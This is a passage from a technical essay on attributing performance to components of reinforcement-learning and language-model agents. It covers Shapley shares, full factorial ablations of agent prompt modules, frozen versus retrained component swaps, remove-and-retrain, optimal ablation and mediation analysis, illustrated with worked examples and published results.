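In their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy initially produces the best response 1 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 20 per cent of the time, and each of many bad responses rarely. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.28, and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. The policy soon produces the mediocre response nearly every time, which brings the average reward close to 0.8. The best response's logit then barely grows, because that response is even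 rarer than before and its reward is only slightly above average.

If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Yet in this example, the true reward has a variance of 0.54 under the initial policy and the faulty one only 0.04. Anyone who chose by variance would pick the slower route to the best response. (The true reward does bring the average close to 0.8 sooner, which may be all the builders need.)

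The same problem can appear when developers write the reward by hand. Shang and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two formatting requirements. When each requirement earned half a point and one was much easier to meet at first, the model sometimes learned only that one. In such cases, the model could learn both if it was rewarded only for meeting both. With some other pairs of requirements, half points worked but the stricter reward did not.

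They also tested whether a better accuracy measure could predict which reward model would work best. Their measure takes the policy into account and ignores ranking mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

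## Testing every combination of modules in language-model agents

Nushi and colleagues could not separate the opposing interactions in their captioning system because they tested only five of the eight combinations of its components. A full factorial design tests every combination. If each of n components has two versions, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which means 8 for three components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. On a robot whose parts learn together, each combination may need its own training run.

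Testing every combination is more practical for language-model agents, which call a language model repeatedly to work through a task. Their modules are often paragraphs of instructions, so researchers can switch one on or off without training anything. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), for instance, tests all eight combinations of three tools in an agent that translates mathematics into a formal proof language.

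### Dividing up the gain

Five components can each join 16 different combinations of the other four, which makes 80 separate effects. The Shapley value reduces them to one number per component. Start with the agent that has none of the components, add them one at a time, and note how much the score changes when component *i* goes in. The average of that change over all n! possible orders is the component's Shapley share:

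φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of components in S, and f is the agent's score, as before. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in S come before *i*. With five components, the effects of adding *i* first and adding it last each have a weight of 1/5. Each of the six cases with two other components already in place has a weight of 1/30.

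The three-action example has only two possible orders of replacement. Exact dynamics change the return by −3 if they are added first and by +2 if they are added second, so their share is the average, −0.5. Exact values change it by 0 if added first and by +5 if added second, so their share is 2.5. The shares sum to 2, which is the total gain from 3 to 5.

*Compositional RL* (2026) explains that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares sum to the whole gain, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the score gets nothing, and each component's shares from two tests add up when the tests are combined into one. These conditions determine how to divide the total gain, but they do not make the components' effects additive. If the shares in the example were fixed amounts, exact dynamics alone would bring the return to 2.5 and exact values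 alone would bring it to 5.5. The true returns are 0 and 3, and a return of 5.5 is impossible because no action earns more than 5.

### Thirty-two versions of one agent

In May 2026, Ming Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, applied this design to five common components of language-model agents. Each is a block of 250 to 450 characters in the prompt:

- Tool use gives the agent commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
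- Reasoning asks it to set out its evidence and what is still missing at each step.
- Reflection asks it after each step whether it is getting closer to the answer.
- Memory asks it to keep track of the facts it has found.
- Planning asks it to plan before each action.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, with up to four steps per question. All 32 agents answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The HotpotQA score, F1, measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The first two columns of numbers below are calculated from Liu's table of the 32 HotpotQA scores.

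| Component | Effect when added first, HotpotQA | Effect when added last, HotpotQA | Share, HotpotQA | Share, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning has a negative share on both benchmarks, and on HotpotQA its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003. It lowered the HotpotQA score in 15 of the 16 combinations it could join. The effect ranged from −0.080, when planning joined tool use alone, to +0.027, when it joined tool use, memory and reasoning. Anyone who only removed components from the full agent would have found planning almost harmless and blamed memory. (*Agent That Matters* reports that removing one member at a time approximates Shapley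 shares well in hierarchical teams of language models, so the shortcut may work better there.)

Liu writes that tool use captures 70 per cent of the scaffold's value, but that is a percentage of the sum of the absolute values of all the shares. The five components together raised the HotpotQA score by 0.163, from 0.047 to 0.210, and the share of tool use alone is larger than that gain.

Some of that share has little to do with searching. The tool-use block includes the command for submitting an answer, so agents without the block lack that command, a confound Liu acknowledges. On GSM8K the shares sum to 0.24, the same as the full agent's score, so the agent with no components must have scored about zero. It may have solved some problems but had no accepted way to submit the answers.

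The best GSM8K agent had tool use, reasoning and reflection, and scored 0.43. The agent with all five components scored 0.24, and the agent with only tool use scored 0.22. Liu attributes the full agent's poor result to planning and memory, but planning caused nearly all of the drop. Adding memory to the best agent lowered its score only to 0.42, and adding planning as well lowered it to 0.24.

Liu also warns against building an agent one component at a time, arguing that any single addition to tool use lowers the GSM8K score, so the search would stop there. In the published scores, however, adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding reasoning raised it to 0.43.

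### Interactions and noise

Liu's evidence about interactions between components seems to conflict. A model in which each component has one fixed effect explains 91.6 per cent of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for every pair of components raises this only to 93.7 per cent, and the larger model predicts scores left out of the fit less accurately. Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive and that builders can assess components independently.

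Yet in the same scores, whether a component helped or harmed often depended on which others were present. Adding reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Liu also looked for cases in which a component helped more, or harmed less, when more of the others were present. In 18 of the 20 largest, the component went from lowering the score to raising it.

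The additive model fits well mainly because tool use alone accounts for 86 per cent of the variance. Fixed effects for the other four components explain only about two-fifths of the rest, so the good fit gives little reason to assess those four independently.

The rest includes random variation as well as interaction, because the 32 scores come from a single run. Liu repeated 16 of the agents with ten random seeds, and some effects nearly disappeared. Adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 0.104 in the original run but by only 0.006 on average across the ten seeds. The reversal for reasoning depends on the agent with tool use, planning, reasoning and reflection, which scored 0.254 in the original run but averaged 0.170 across the ten seeds.

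The largest interaction Liu found involves tool use, reasoning and reflection. In the original run, the interaction between reasoning and reflection was 0.126 in agents with tools and −0.048 in agents without them. The difference of about 0.175 is the three-way interaction, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352. Liu calls the finding exploratory. Over ten runs, the interaction between reasoning and reflection in agents with tools was 0.045 rather than 0.126, so the original estimate was probably too high.

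The evidence that planning hurts performance is stronger. In the ten-run averages, adding planning lowered the score in all three available comparisons, by 0.011, 0.034 and 0.050. The full agent also still scored lower than tool use alone, averaging 0.177 against 0.233 (p = 0.023), though it scored higher in two of the ten runs.

Liu's broader finding, that some smaller agent matched or beat the full one in every setting, is less informative than it sounds. If all 32 agents were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the full agent would come first in about one test in 32. Picking the best of the other 31 also favours agents that scored well by luck, as in the optimizer's curse.

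### Other models and other wordings

On Llama-3.1-70B, a larger version of the model, adding reflection to tool use raised the HotpotQA score by 0.072, as much as it had lowered the smaller model's score in the original run. The best agents scored 0.441, compared with 0.372 for the agent with all five components and 0.369 for the agent with tool use alone. The difference between 0.441 and 0.372 is not statistically significant (p = 0.13, from one run). Under the Shapley formula, applied to the 32 scores for this model, tool use has a share of 0.30 and planning has a share of −0.02, so planning still looks mildly harmful.

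Liu tested eight combinations with Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, and all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The paper also mentions a 5 per cent loss from adding memory, which is too large to fit within that range. Liu suggests that more capable models tolerate unnecessary instructions better. This is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways, and Liu tested none of the largest commercial ones.

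The components' effects also depend on how Liu worded their prompts. Tool use alone beat the full agent by 3 to 20 per cent in all three paraphrased versions of the prompts, but the rankings of six agents agreed only weakly between versions, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. In a preliminary test, reordering the blocks changed some scores considerably, and for tool use with planning the best order scored 62 per cent higher than the worst. The negative share therefore applies to one 295-character instruction to plan, not to planning in general. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) likewise limits its own results to a particular planning scaffold.

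A longer prompt might lower an agent's score whatever the prompt contains. To test this, Liu replaced the components with meaningless text of the same length, and the score fell from about 0.2 to 0.03 or less. But the padding apparently replaced the tools too, and agents without tools also score that low, so the drop may come from losing the tools. Adding padding to an agent that keeps its tools would be a better test.

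### Exchanging the model behind each module

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CapaBench, which keeps every module of an agent in place and changes the language model that runs it. The agent has four modules: planning breaks the task into steps at the start, reasoning is for working out what to do next, action turns that into a command, and reflection generates comments on failures. By default, Llama3-8B runs all four. Another model, sometimes a stronger one, then replaces it in every possible subset of the modules, which gives 16 combinations for each model tested. These are frozen swaps, since no module trains on the others' new outputs.

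Yang and colleagues tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks in seven areas, from online shopping to theorem proving. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the action module accounted for 0.442 out of a total gain of 0.654 in mathematics. In operating-system tasks, where the agent discovers much of what it needs by issuing commands, the reasoning module accounted for 0.458 out of 0.598. The reflection module accounted for at most 0.069 in any area with any model.

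A module's share can hide how much its effect varies with the other modules present, as the full results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems show. Giving Claude only the planning module lowered accuracy from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent. This is a loss of eight problems, which may be noise, though Yang and colleagues describe it as an improvement. When Claude already had the reasoning and action modules, adding planning raised accuracy from 69.6 to 78.0 per cent. Planning's share, 0.021, is the average over all such cases.

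Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, a later version of the study, that the strongest positive interactions in mathematics and theorem proving are consistently between reasoning and action. Claude's algebra scores do not fit this pattern. Upgrading reasoning alone adds 16.4 points and upgrading action alone adds 37.2, but upgrading both adds 48.0, 5.6 less than the sum.

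### Using shares to predict new combinations

Yang and colleagues also used the shares to choose new mixtures of models. For each module, they took the model with the highest share, then tested the resulting agent. If shares were fixed amounts, this agent's score would be the Llama3-8B baseline plus the four highest shares. The last column below gives that sum, calculated from the published shares. All numbers are percentages.

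| Tasks | Best single model | Recommended mixture | Baseline plus highest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 38 | 43 | 63 |
| Navigation planning | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| Ticket ordering | 63 | 67 | 96 |
| Mathematics | 87 | 84 | 96 |
| Theorem proving | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| Robot cooperation | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Operating system | 61 | 61 | 65 |

The mixture beat the best single model in four areas, matched it in two and lost in mathematics to Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules. So the shares were a useful guide to which models to try, but the 2026 paper's claim that the recommended agents were consistently the strongest is not quite right.

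The sums predicted the score accurately only where most or all of the modules came from one model. In robot cooperation, Claude had the highest share for every module, so the "mixture" was Claude alone and the sum matched its score by construction. In theorem proving, Claude had the highest share for every module except planning. In ticket ordering, Mixtral had the highest share for planning, GPT-4-turbo for reasoning and reflection, and Claude for action, and the sum was 29 points too high.

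One reason is that the experiments behind the shares never combined these models. They tested Mixtral's plans in agents where Mixtral or Llama3-8B ran the other modules, so they don't show how well GPT-4-turbo would use one of those plans. The optimizer's curse probably also inflates the highest of the nine shares for each module. A direct search would avoid both problems, but nine models in four modules make 6,561 possible agents. Yang and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best agent.

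Liu adds a block of instructions to an agent that lacked it, and CapaBench replaces one fallible model with another, so neither study installs a perfect module. Planning's share of −0.029 in Liu's agents therefore cannot be used to estimate what a perfect planner would contribute.

### Different inputs and negative shares

A component's share is an average over agents in which it does different amounts and kinds of work. In CapaBench's operating-system tasks that use Ubuntu, reflection runs only after a command has failed. A better action module issues fewer commands that fail, so the choice of action module affects which mistakes reflection explains and how often it runs, from constantly to almost never. Similarly, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that good planning may prevent errors that would otherwise have triggered an evaluation step.

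A share near zero can therefore hide large effects. Reflection's share on HotpotQA is +0.004, but in the original run it lowered the score by 0.072 when it joined tool use and raised it by 0.107 when it joined tool use, planning and reasoning. (Some of that range is noise, as with the other single-run effects.)

A negative share does not mean that the component is faulty. The exact dynamics in the three-action example make no errors, yet their share is −0.5. In CapaBench, GLM-4-air's planning module has a share of −0.195 in ticket ordering and +0.106 in online shopping. The action module of Llama3-70B, a much larger model than the default, has a share of −0.275 in ticket ordering. When Llama3-70B ran all four modules, the agent's accuracy was 1.6 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the default. Llama3-70B may have chosen bad flights, or it may have presented good ones in a form that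 the scoring program did not accept, and the share would be negative in either case.

Yang and colleagues found some agreement between the shares and the quality of modules tested separately. They took 2,180 single steps from successful algebra runs, had each model respond to them, and had another language model grade the responses. Across the models, the grades correlated with the shares at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. But a generally strong model will tend to do well on both measures, so the correlations may reflect overall ability more than the quality of a particular module. Because the steps came from successful runs, the test also left out the bad inputs a module gets from a failing agent.

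The shares also depend on the default model. On the robot tasks, Yang and colleagues changed the default from Llama3-8B to GPT-3.5-turbo and checked how often two models kept the same order. The order held in 92 per cent of pairs for reasoning, 86 for action, 72 for planning and 58 for reflection. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, so a model's rank as a reflection module depended largely on which model ran the rest of the agent.

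## What each ablation design can separate

A component's share of the blame depends on which versions of the other components the test includes. Builders therefore have to decide what to hold fixed before they measure, based on what they want to know.

### Swap-in, swap-out and all combinations

A single swap-in test replaces one component with a perfect version and leaves the others as learned. Hamrick and colleagues ran one when they let trained MuZero agents search with the simulator instead of their learned model. The test measures how much the agent, as it stands, gains or loses from perfect dynamics. It is a misleading measure of the learned model's faults, because those faults may have masked errors in other components, or a fault in another component may block the gain.

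A single swap-out test uses one learned component and keeps every other component exact. Jafferjee and colleagues came close to this design when they added one mistake to a perfect model of Borderworld. The test measures how much the component's errors would still reduce performance if everything else were perfect, so it suits a team deciding which component will eventually need the most work. It can be a poor guide to improving the present agent. In the three-action example, the learned values lose 5 points when the dynamics are exact, but replacing them in the present agent would gain nothing.

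Testing all combinations, as Liu did with 32 language-model agents, measures both kinds of effect and every interaction. Nushi and colleagues recommend correcting components jointly because correcting either of two consecutive components alone may not help, even when correcting both would help a lot. They also specify that workers should correct a later component only after the earlier corrections have gone through the system, since those corrections change the later component's input.

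The interaction is harder to measure than the effect of one swap because it combines four scores instead of two, each with its own noise. If every score has a standard error of 3 points, the effect of one swap has a standard error of about 4.2 and the interaction has one of 6. Measuring the interaction with the same precision therefore takes twice as many runs. The same design works for repairs within a component, such as the two changes to MBPO's model that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested separately and together.

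Even a complete set of scores doesn't show why two components interact. Masking, induced shift and selection could all produce the same four scores, so builders also have to measure the components' errors.

### Measuring induced shift

Take a component that the swap leaves unchanged, such as the value function, and let e(s) be its estimate at state *s* minus the true value. The planner queries the value function at some set of states before the swap and at another set afterwards. Then

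shift term = mean of e over the states queried after the swap − mean of e over the states queried before it

If the component also retrains, its error changes from e to e′, which adds

learning term = mean of (e′ − e) over the states queried after the swap

The two terms sum to the whole change in the component's mean error. The three-action example, where the planner queries one predicted state for each action, gives these values:

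| Agent | States queried | Errors of the value function | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned dynamics, original values | w, y, w | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| exact dynamics, original values | x, y, z | 0, 0, 10 | 10/3 |
| exact dynamics, relearned values | x, y, z | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The shift term is 10/3, although no weight in the value function has changed. Relearning then contributes −10/3.

The same figures separate shift from selection. With learned dynamics, the planner chooses B, where the error is zero. With exact dynamics it chooses C, where the error is 10. Of that increase, 10/3 comes from querying worse states on average, and the other 20/3 comes from picking the state with the largest overestimate.

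The shift term can be large even when the swap helps. With a value of −10 at z, the term would be −10/3, just as large in magnitude, but the swap would raise the return. The term can also be near zero when the estimates at the new states are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the mean, so it helps to report the mean absolute error as well.

For a simulated robot, builders can estimate the error e(s) by resetting the simulator to a sample of the queried states and running the policy from each. If the policy has changed, the true values change too. Suppose the network outputs 40 for a posture from which the old policy earned 30 and the new one earns 50. The error goes from +10 to −10 even though the output stays the same. In that case, builders should report the change in the true value separately from the change in the estimate.

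The split also depends on the order of the steps. In the example, both terms would be zero if we measured the learning term on the old states and then the shift with the relearned values. The formula above measures the shift with the old weights because a frozen swap would use them.

### Partial corrections

Instead of replacing a component completely, researchers can correct it by degrees or only in certain states.

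Graded interpolation blends the learned component's output with the exact component's output, as Sims and colleagues did with dynamics models. The proportion of the blend varies while all other settings stay the same. This can reveal that a modest improvement helps while a larger one does harm, which a single swap would not reveal.

But a blend may be a poor imitation of an improved learned model. It shrinks the error in every state by the same proportion, whereas extra training usually reduces the error more in some states than in others and may increase it in some. Wu and colleagues' improved disparity model reduced the average error but increased it for distant objects, and car detection got worse. Blending the original disparities with the exact ones would have reduced the error at every distance, and car detection might well have improved steadily.

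Correcting only chosen states tests whether errors in those states are enough to explain a failure. Sims and colleagues did this by supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states. If this fixes the failure, repairing those states is sufficient in that agent, but other repairs might work too. Any set of correct values might stabilise training, so a good comparison is to correct the same number of randomly chosen states.

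The outcome again depends on the other components. In the three-action example, correcting the value of z raises the return from 0 to 5 if the dynamics are exact and has no effect if they are learned. A team that tried this correction on the all-learned agent would wrongly conclude that the error at z never matters.

### Frozen and retrained tests

Image classification clearly shows how far frozen and retrained tests can disagree. To find out which pixels matter to a classifier, researchers often blank some of them and see how much accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every image with the average colour, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

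| Network | Images in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| trained on intact images | intact | 76.68% |
| trained on intact images | 90% blanked | 0.5% |
| trained on blanked images | 90% blanked | 63.53% |

The score fell 76 points in the frozen test, but a network of the same design recovered 63 of them when trained on blanked images. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar input, and at most 13 points came from missing information.

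A frozen test can also get the order of importance wrong. Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. The frozen model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the useless features had mattered. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

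Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, however, tests a different network from the one the researchers wanted to explain. If two features carry the same information, removing either one does not reduce performance after retraining, even if the original network relied on only one of them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest removing different fractions of the features, so that a sharp drop in performance shows when the last copy of the information is gone.

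Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further problem with the test, which researchers use to compare methods that map which pixels a network relies on. A map does well if removing its highest-ranked pixels greatly lowers the retrained accuracy. Suppose an image has two pixels and the correct label always equals the first. If a network relies on the second pixel, an accurate map marks that pixel, but removing it does not lower the retrained accuracy. A map that always marks the first pixel does better in the test, even though it contains no information about the network.

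Real maps show a similar bias. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet a Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues attribute this to blurred maps removing pixels in solid patches. On one dataset, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels scored 71 per cent, but those retrained on images missing a random rectangle of the same area scored 28 per cent. The score therefore depended partly on the shape of the removed region.

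Retraining an agent with exact dynamics also tests a different agent. Swapping in the exact dynamics while keeping the other components frozen combines the usefulness of the new component with the damage from unfamiliar input. The difference between the two results measures how much the other components adapt.

### Lost information and misleading input

Researchers can also reduce the damage from unfamiliar input without retraining. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways that disabling part of a network does harm. Deletion removes information that the later parts need, while spoofing gives them misleading information, because the replacement still looks like an output. The replacement may resemble the output for a different input or conflict with the other signals in a way that never happened in training.

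To isolate the effect of deleting a component, this design replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. Suppose a component outputs 1 or 3 equally often and the next part squares it, so the correct results are 1 and 9. If damage is measured as average squared error, the best constant is √5 (about 2.24), because its square is 5, the average of the correct results.

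| Replacement for the output | Result after squaring | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 41 |
| the output for a random input | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| the average output, 2 | 4 | 17 |
| the best constant, about 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

None of these replacements contains information about the current input, so the loss beyond 16 must come from spoofing. Zeroing the component would make it look more than twice as important as it is. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does better than the best constant. Even the best constant may leave some spoofing, since every possible constant might give the rest of the agent false information.

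They applied the method to GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences that it should complete with one of two names. Replacing a typical component's output with the best constant caused 11 per cent of the loss caused by zeroing it, 18 per cent of the loss caused by substituting its output on another input, and 33 per cent of the loss caused by substituting its average output. Much of the loss measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

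The same problem can arise when builders remove an agent's value function. If a fall ends the episode, the future value after it is zero. Setting the value function to zero everywhere would therefore make staying upright look no better than falling at the last planned step. A value of 50 everywhere except after a fall would at least preserve the difference.

An oracle swap deletes nothing, since the new output is exact. But it can have an effect like the second kind of spoofing, because correct predictions may give the value function states unlike any it was trained on.

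### Holding the data fixed

In a retrained swap, the new component affects learning directly and also indirectly, by changing how the agent acts and therefore what data it collects. To separate these effects, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired two agents of the same design. The active agent plays an Atari game and learns in the usual way. The passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. Both use Double-DQN, a model-free method in which the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q.

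The passive agent usually failed, although its active twin learned to play well from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three-quarters of states, on average across 57 games. They assigned similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but agreed less on the values of other actions. As in offline training, the actions that the passive agent overrates may appear too rarely in the data for it to correct its mistakes.

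Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- They gave the passive agent the active agent's bootstrapped targets. This removed its overestimation relative to the active agent but closed only a small part of the performance gap.
- They copied a trained agent, froze the original and let it go on playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy began with identical weights and still deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games.
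- They trained such a copy to predict the returns actually observed, without bootstrapping. It predicted well for the frozen agent's usual actions, but its own play still collapsed.
- They let the passive agent contribute to its own data. A share of 10 to 20 per cent helped substantially, and half eliminated the gap.

They conclude that the problem arises because the network generalises wrongly to actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping only amplifies it. This is consistent with the edge-of-reach results, in which bootstrapping drove values up without limit, because in a game a small error can be enough to make the wrong action look best.

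The copied agents also show why the shift term matters. Their average error on the old agent's data was small, but once they chose their own actions, they depended on estimates that those data had hardly constrained.

The same pairing can test a component. Builders record the old agent's data and train two passive learners on it, one with the old dynamics model and one with the new. Since both learn from the same data, better data collection cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing the new model's learner with the active agent instead would be misleading, because a passive learner tends to do badly even when no component has changed. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil controlled the data more simply by feeding a SAC agent's stored experience to MBPO's dynamics model.

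Fixing the data also excludes any benefit from better exploration. If a new dynamics model would mainly help the robot find long strides, testing it with passive learners could make it look useless.

### A control swap

Any replacement might harm a frozen agent whose other components have adapted to the old part. A control swap tests for this by installing an equally good learned component from another training run. Suppose the walker scores 60, exact dynamics lower its score to 20, and a second learned model lowers it to 35. Then 25 of the 40 lost points could come from separating components that trained together, and only the other 15 need an explanation specific to exact dynamics.

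It is unclear whether anyone has used this control with a model-based agent. In what may be the closest experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on targets from its separately initialised twin. But the twin's values were better than the passive agent's own, and they didn't replace a component in a finished agent.

The control is difficult to run for two reasons. First, "equally good" must be defined by how well the models support the agent's choice of actions, because dynamics models with the same measured accuracy can lead to very different rewards. A reasonable choice is to match the models on the returns they produce in their own agents and on their errors in the receiving agent's states. Second, the two runs must represent states in the same way. Joint angles meet this condition, but a model like TD-MPC2's uses a state representation learned by its own encoder, so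 a model from another run would probably fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

A retrained swap doesn't need a separate control of this kind, because repeating the training with different random seeds already shows how much agents with equivalent components vary.

### Direct and mediated effects

Mediation analysis, a method used in epidemiology, can separate frozen and retrained effects. It estimates how much of an exposure's effect passes through something the exposure changes. For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines how much of smoking's effect on stroke passes through the widening of small veins. When an agent retrains with exact dynamics, the exact dynamics are the exposure and the relearned value function is the mediator.

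*A unification of mediation and interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014) divides the total effect into four parts. In the score Y, the first subscript is 1 for exact dynamics and 0 for learned dynamics, and the second is 1 for the relearned values and 0 for the original values. M₀ is 1 if the agent has the relearned values without the swap, and M₁ is 1 if it has them with the swap, so here M₀ = 0 and M₁ = 1. The formulas below follow *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*, and the last column applies them to the three-action example, where Y₀₀ = 3, Y₁₀ = 0, Y₀₁ = 3 and Y₁₁ = 5.

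| Part | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | −3 |
| Reference interaction | (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × M₀ | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) | 5 |
| Pure indirect effect | (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) | 0 |

The sum is 2, the effect of the retrained swap. The frozen swap measures the direct effect, −3, and the difference between the two swaps, 5, is the effect that passes through the value function. Explaining that 5 requires testing one more agent, which combines the relearned values with the old dynamics. It earns 3, no more than the original agent, so the relearned values help only when combined with the new dynamics.

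*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the active protein works alone, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, even though the treatment works.

The analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* describes this assumption as often ignored, and randomising the exposure does not guarantee it. Builders satisfy it when they install both components themselves, but they may not if they treat the states the robot happens to visit as the mediator, since a lucky initialisation could lead to both better states and a higher score.

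Most agents also have several mediators, because the policy, the value function and perhaps the reward model all retrain. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* shows that the effects measured along each path with the others switched off need not sum to the total effect. Switching the paths on one after another gives effects that sum to the total, but each path's share then depends on the order.

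*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to trace the effect of a single action, rather than a component swap, through a sequence of decisions. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient for sepsis and the treatment fails. The paper estimates an 82 per cent probability that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI system at step 10.

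The override changes the patient's condition and what the clinician and the AI system do later. To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues first change only the later decisions to what they would have been after the override, without letting the override itself affect the patient. This accounts for 0.374 of the 0.82. They then add the override's effect on the patient, which accounts for the other 0.446. If each effect were measured alone, the two would not always add up to the total, because they can interact. Measuring the effect on the patient after the later decisions have changed avoids this by including any interaction in the patient's part.

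The method requires assumptions about chance events, because a record of what happened doesn't determine what would have happened after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the random influences are independent and satisfy noise monotonicity, which roughly means that a higher value of the random influence never leads to a next state lower in some fixed ordering. Any such decision process has a model that satisfies this condition, so observations alone cannot refute it. A deterministic simulator removes most of the difficulty, since researchers can reset it and try the other action.

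### Dividing an interaction

All these designs can measure an interaction, but none of them determines how much of it belongs to each component. In the three-action example, the swap-in effects are −3 for the dynamics and 0 for the values, the interaction is 5, and the total gain is 2. At least three divisions fit these numbers:

| Rule | Dynamics | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole interaction to the dynamics | 2 | 0 |
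| Give the whole interaction to the values | −3 | 5 |
| Divide it equally (the Shapley shares) | −0.5 | 2.5 |

More experiments cannot help us choose between the rules for apportioning blame. There are only four possible agents, we know their scores exactly, and every rule is consistent with those scores.

Knowing every error does not settle which component to blame, because the harmful error and the smallest repair can be in different components. In this example, the value function is wrong about z, and that mistake causes the loss when the dynamics are exact. But the smallest repair to the original agent is in the dynamics model. Correcting that model's prediction for A alone raises the return from 3 to 5, while correcting the whole value function leaves it at 3.

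The conditions behind the Shapley value select one way to divide the interaction, but they set requirements for a fair rule rather than describe the agent. For example, a team that buys its dynamics model from a supplier and can change only the value function has good reason to attribute the whole interaction to the value function. VanderWeele's method reports the interaction separately instead of dividing it, which is usually safer when the division would not affect a decision.

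### Matching designs to questions

| Question | Design | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Should we install a better component in this finished agent? | frozen swap-in | the replacement component |
| Should we spend the next year improving this component? | retrained swap-in | new training runs, with the other settings retuned |
| What would this component's errors cost if the rest were perfect? | swap-out | exact versions of all the others |
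| Does one component's effect depend on another? | all combinations | four agents for two components |
| Would a partial improvement help? | graded interpolation | a blend that resembles real improvements |
| Are errors in certain states enough to cause the failure? | correction restricted to those states | the correct outputs there |
| Did the swap expose existing errors in another component? | shift accounting | true values for a sample of queried states |
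| Would any change of component have done harm? | control swap | a matched component from another run |
| Does the gain require new data? | two passive learners | recordings from the old agent |
| How much of the effect comes from relearning? | frozen and retrained swaps together | the relearned component, also tested with the old one |

### A protocol for two components

One example is a walking robot with a learned dynamics model, a learned value function and a fixed planner. The value function estimates the return of a simple handwritten walking controller, so its correct output is well defined. It learns from rollouts of that controller inside the dynamics model, starting from states the robot has visited. The exact replacement for the value function computes the return by resetting the simulator to the state being evaluated and running the controller.

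1. Train ten agents with learned dynamics, using ten random seeds.
2. Train ten more with the simulator as their dynamics model, using the same seeds. This brings the total to 20 training runs.
3. Without further training, assemble seven versions of the agent for each seed, or 70 in all. The table below lists them.
4. Test every version from the same 20 starting states, which takes 1,400 episodes.
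5. In each version with a learned value function, sample the states that the planner queries and measure the errors there.

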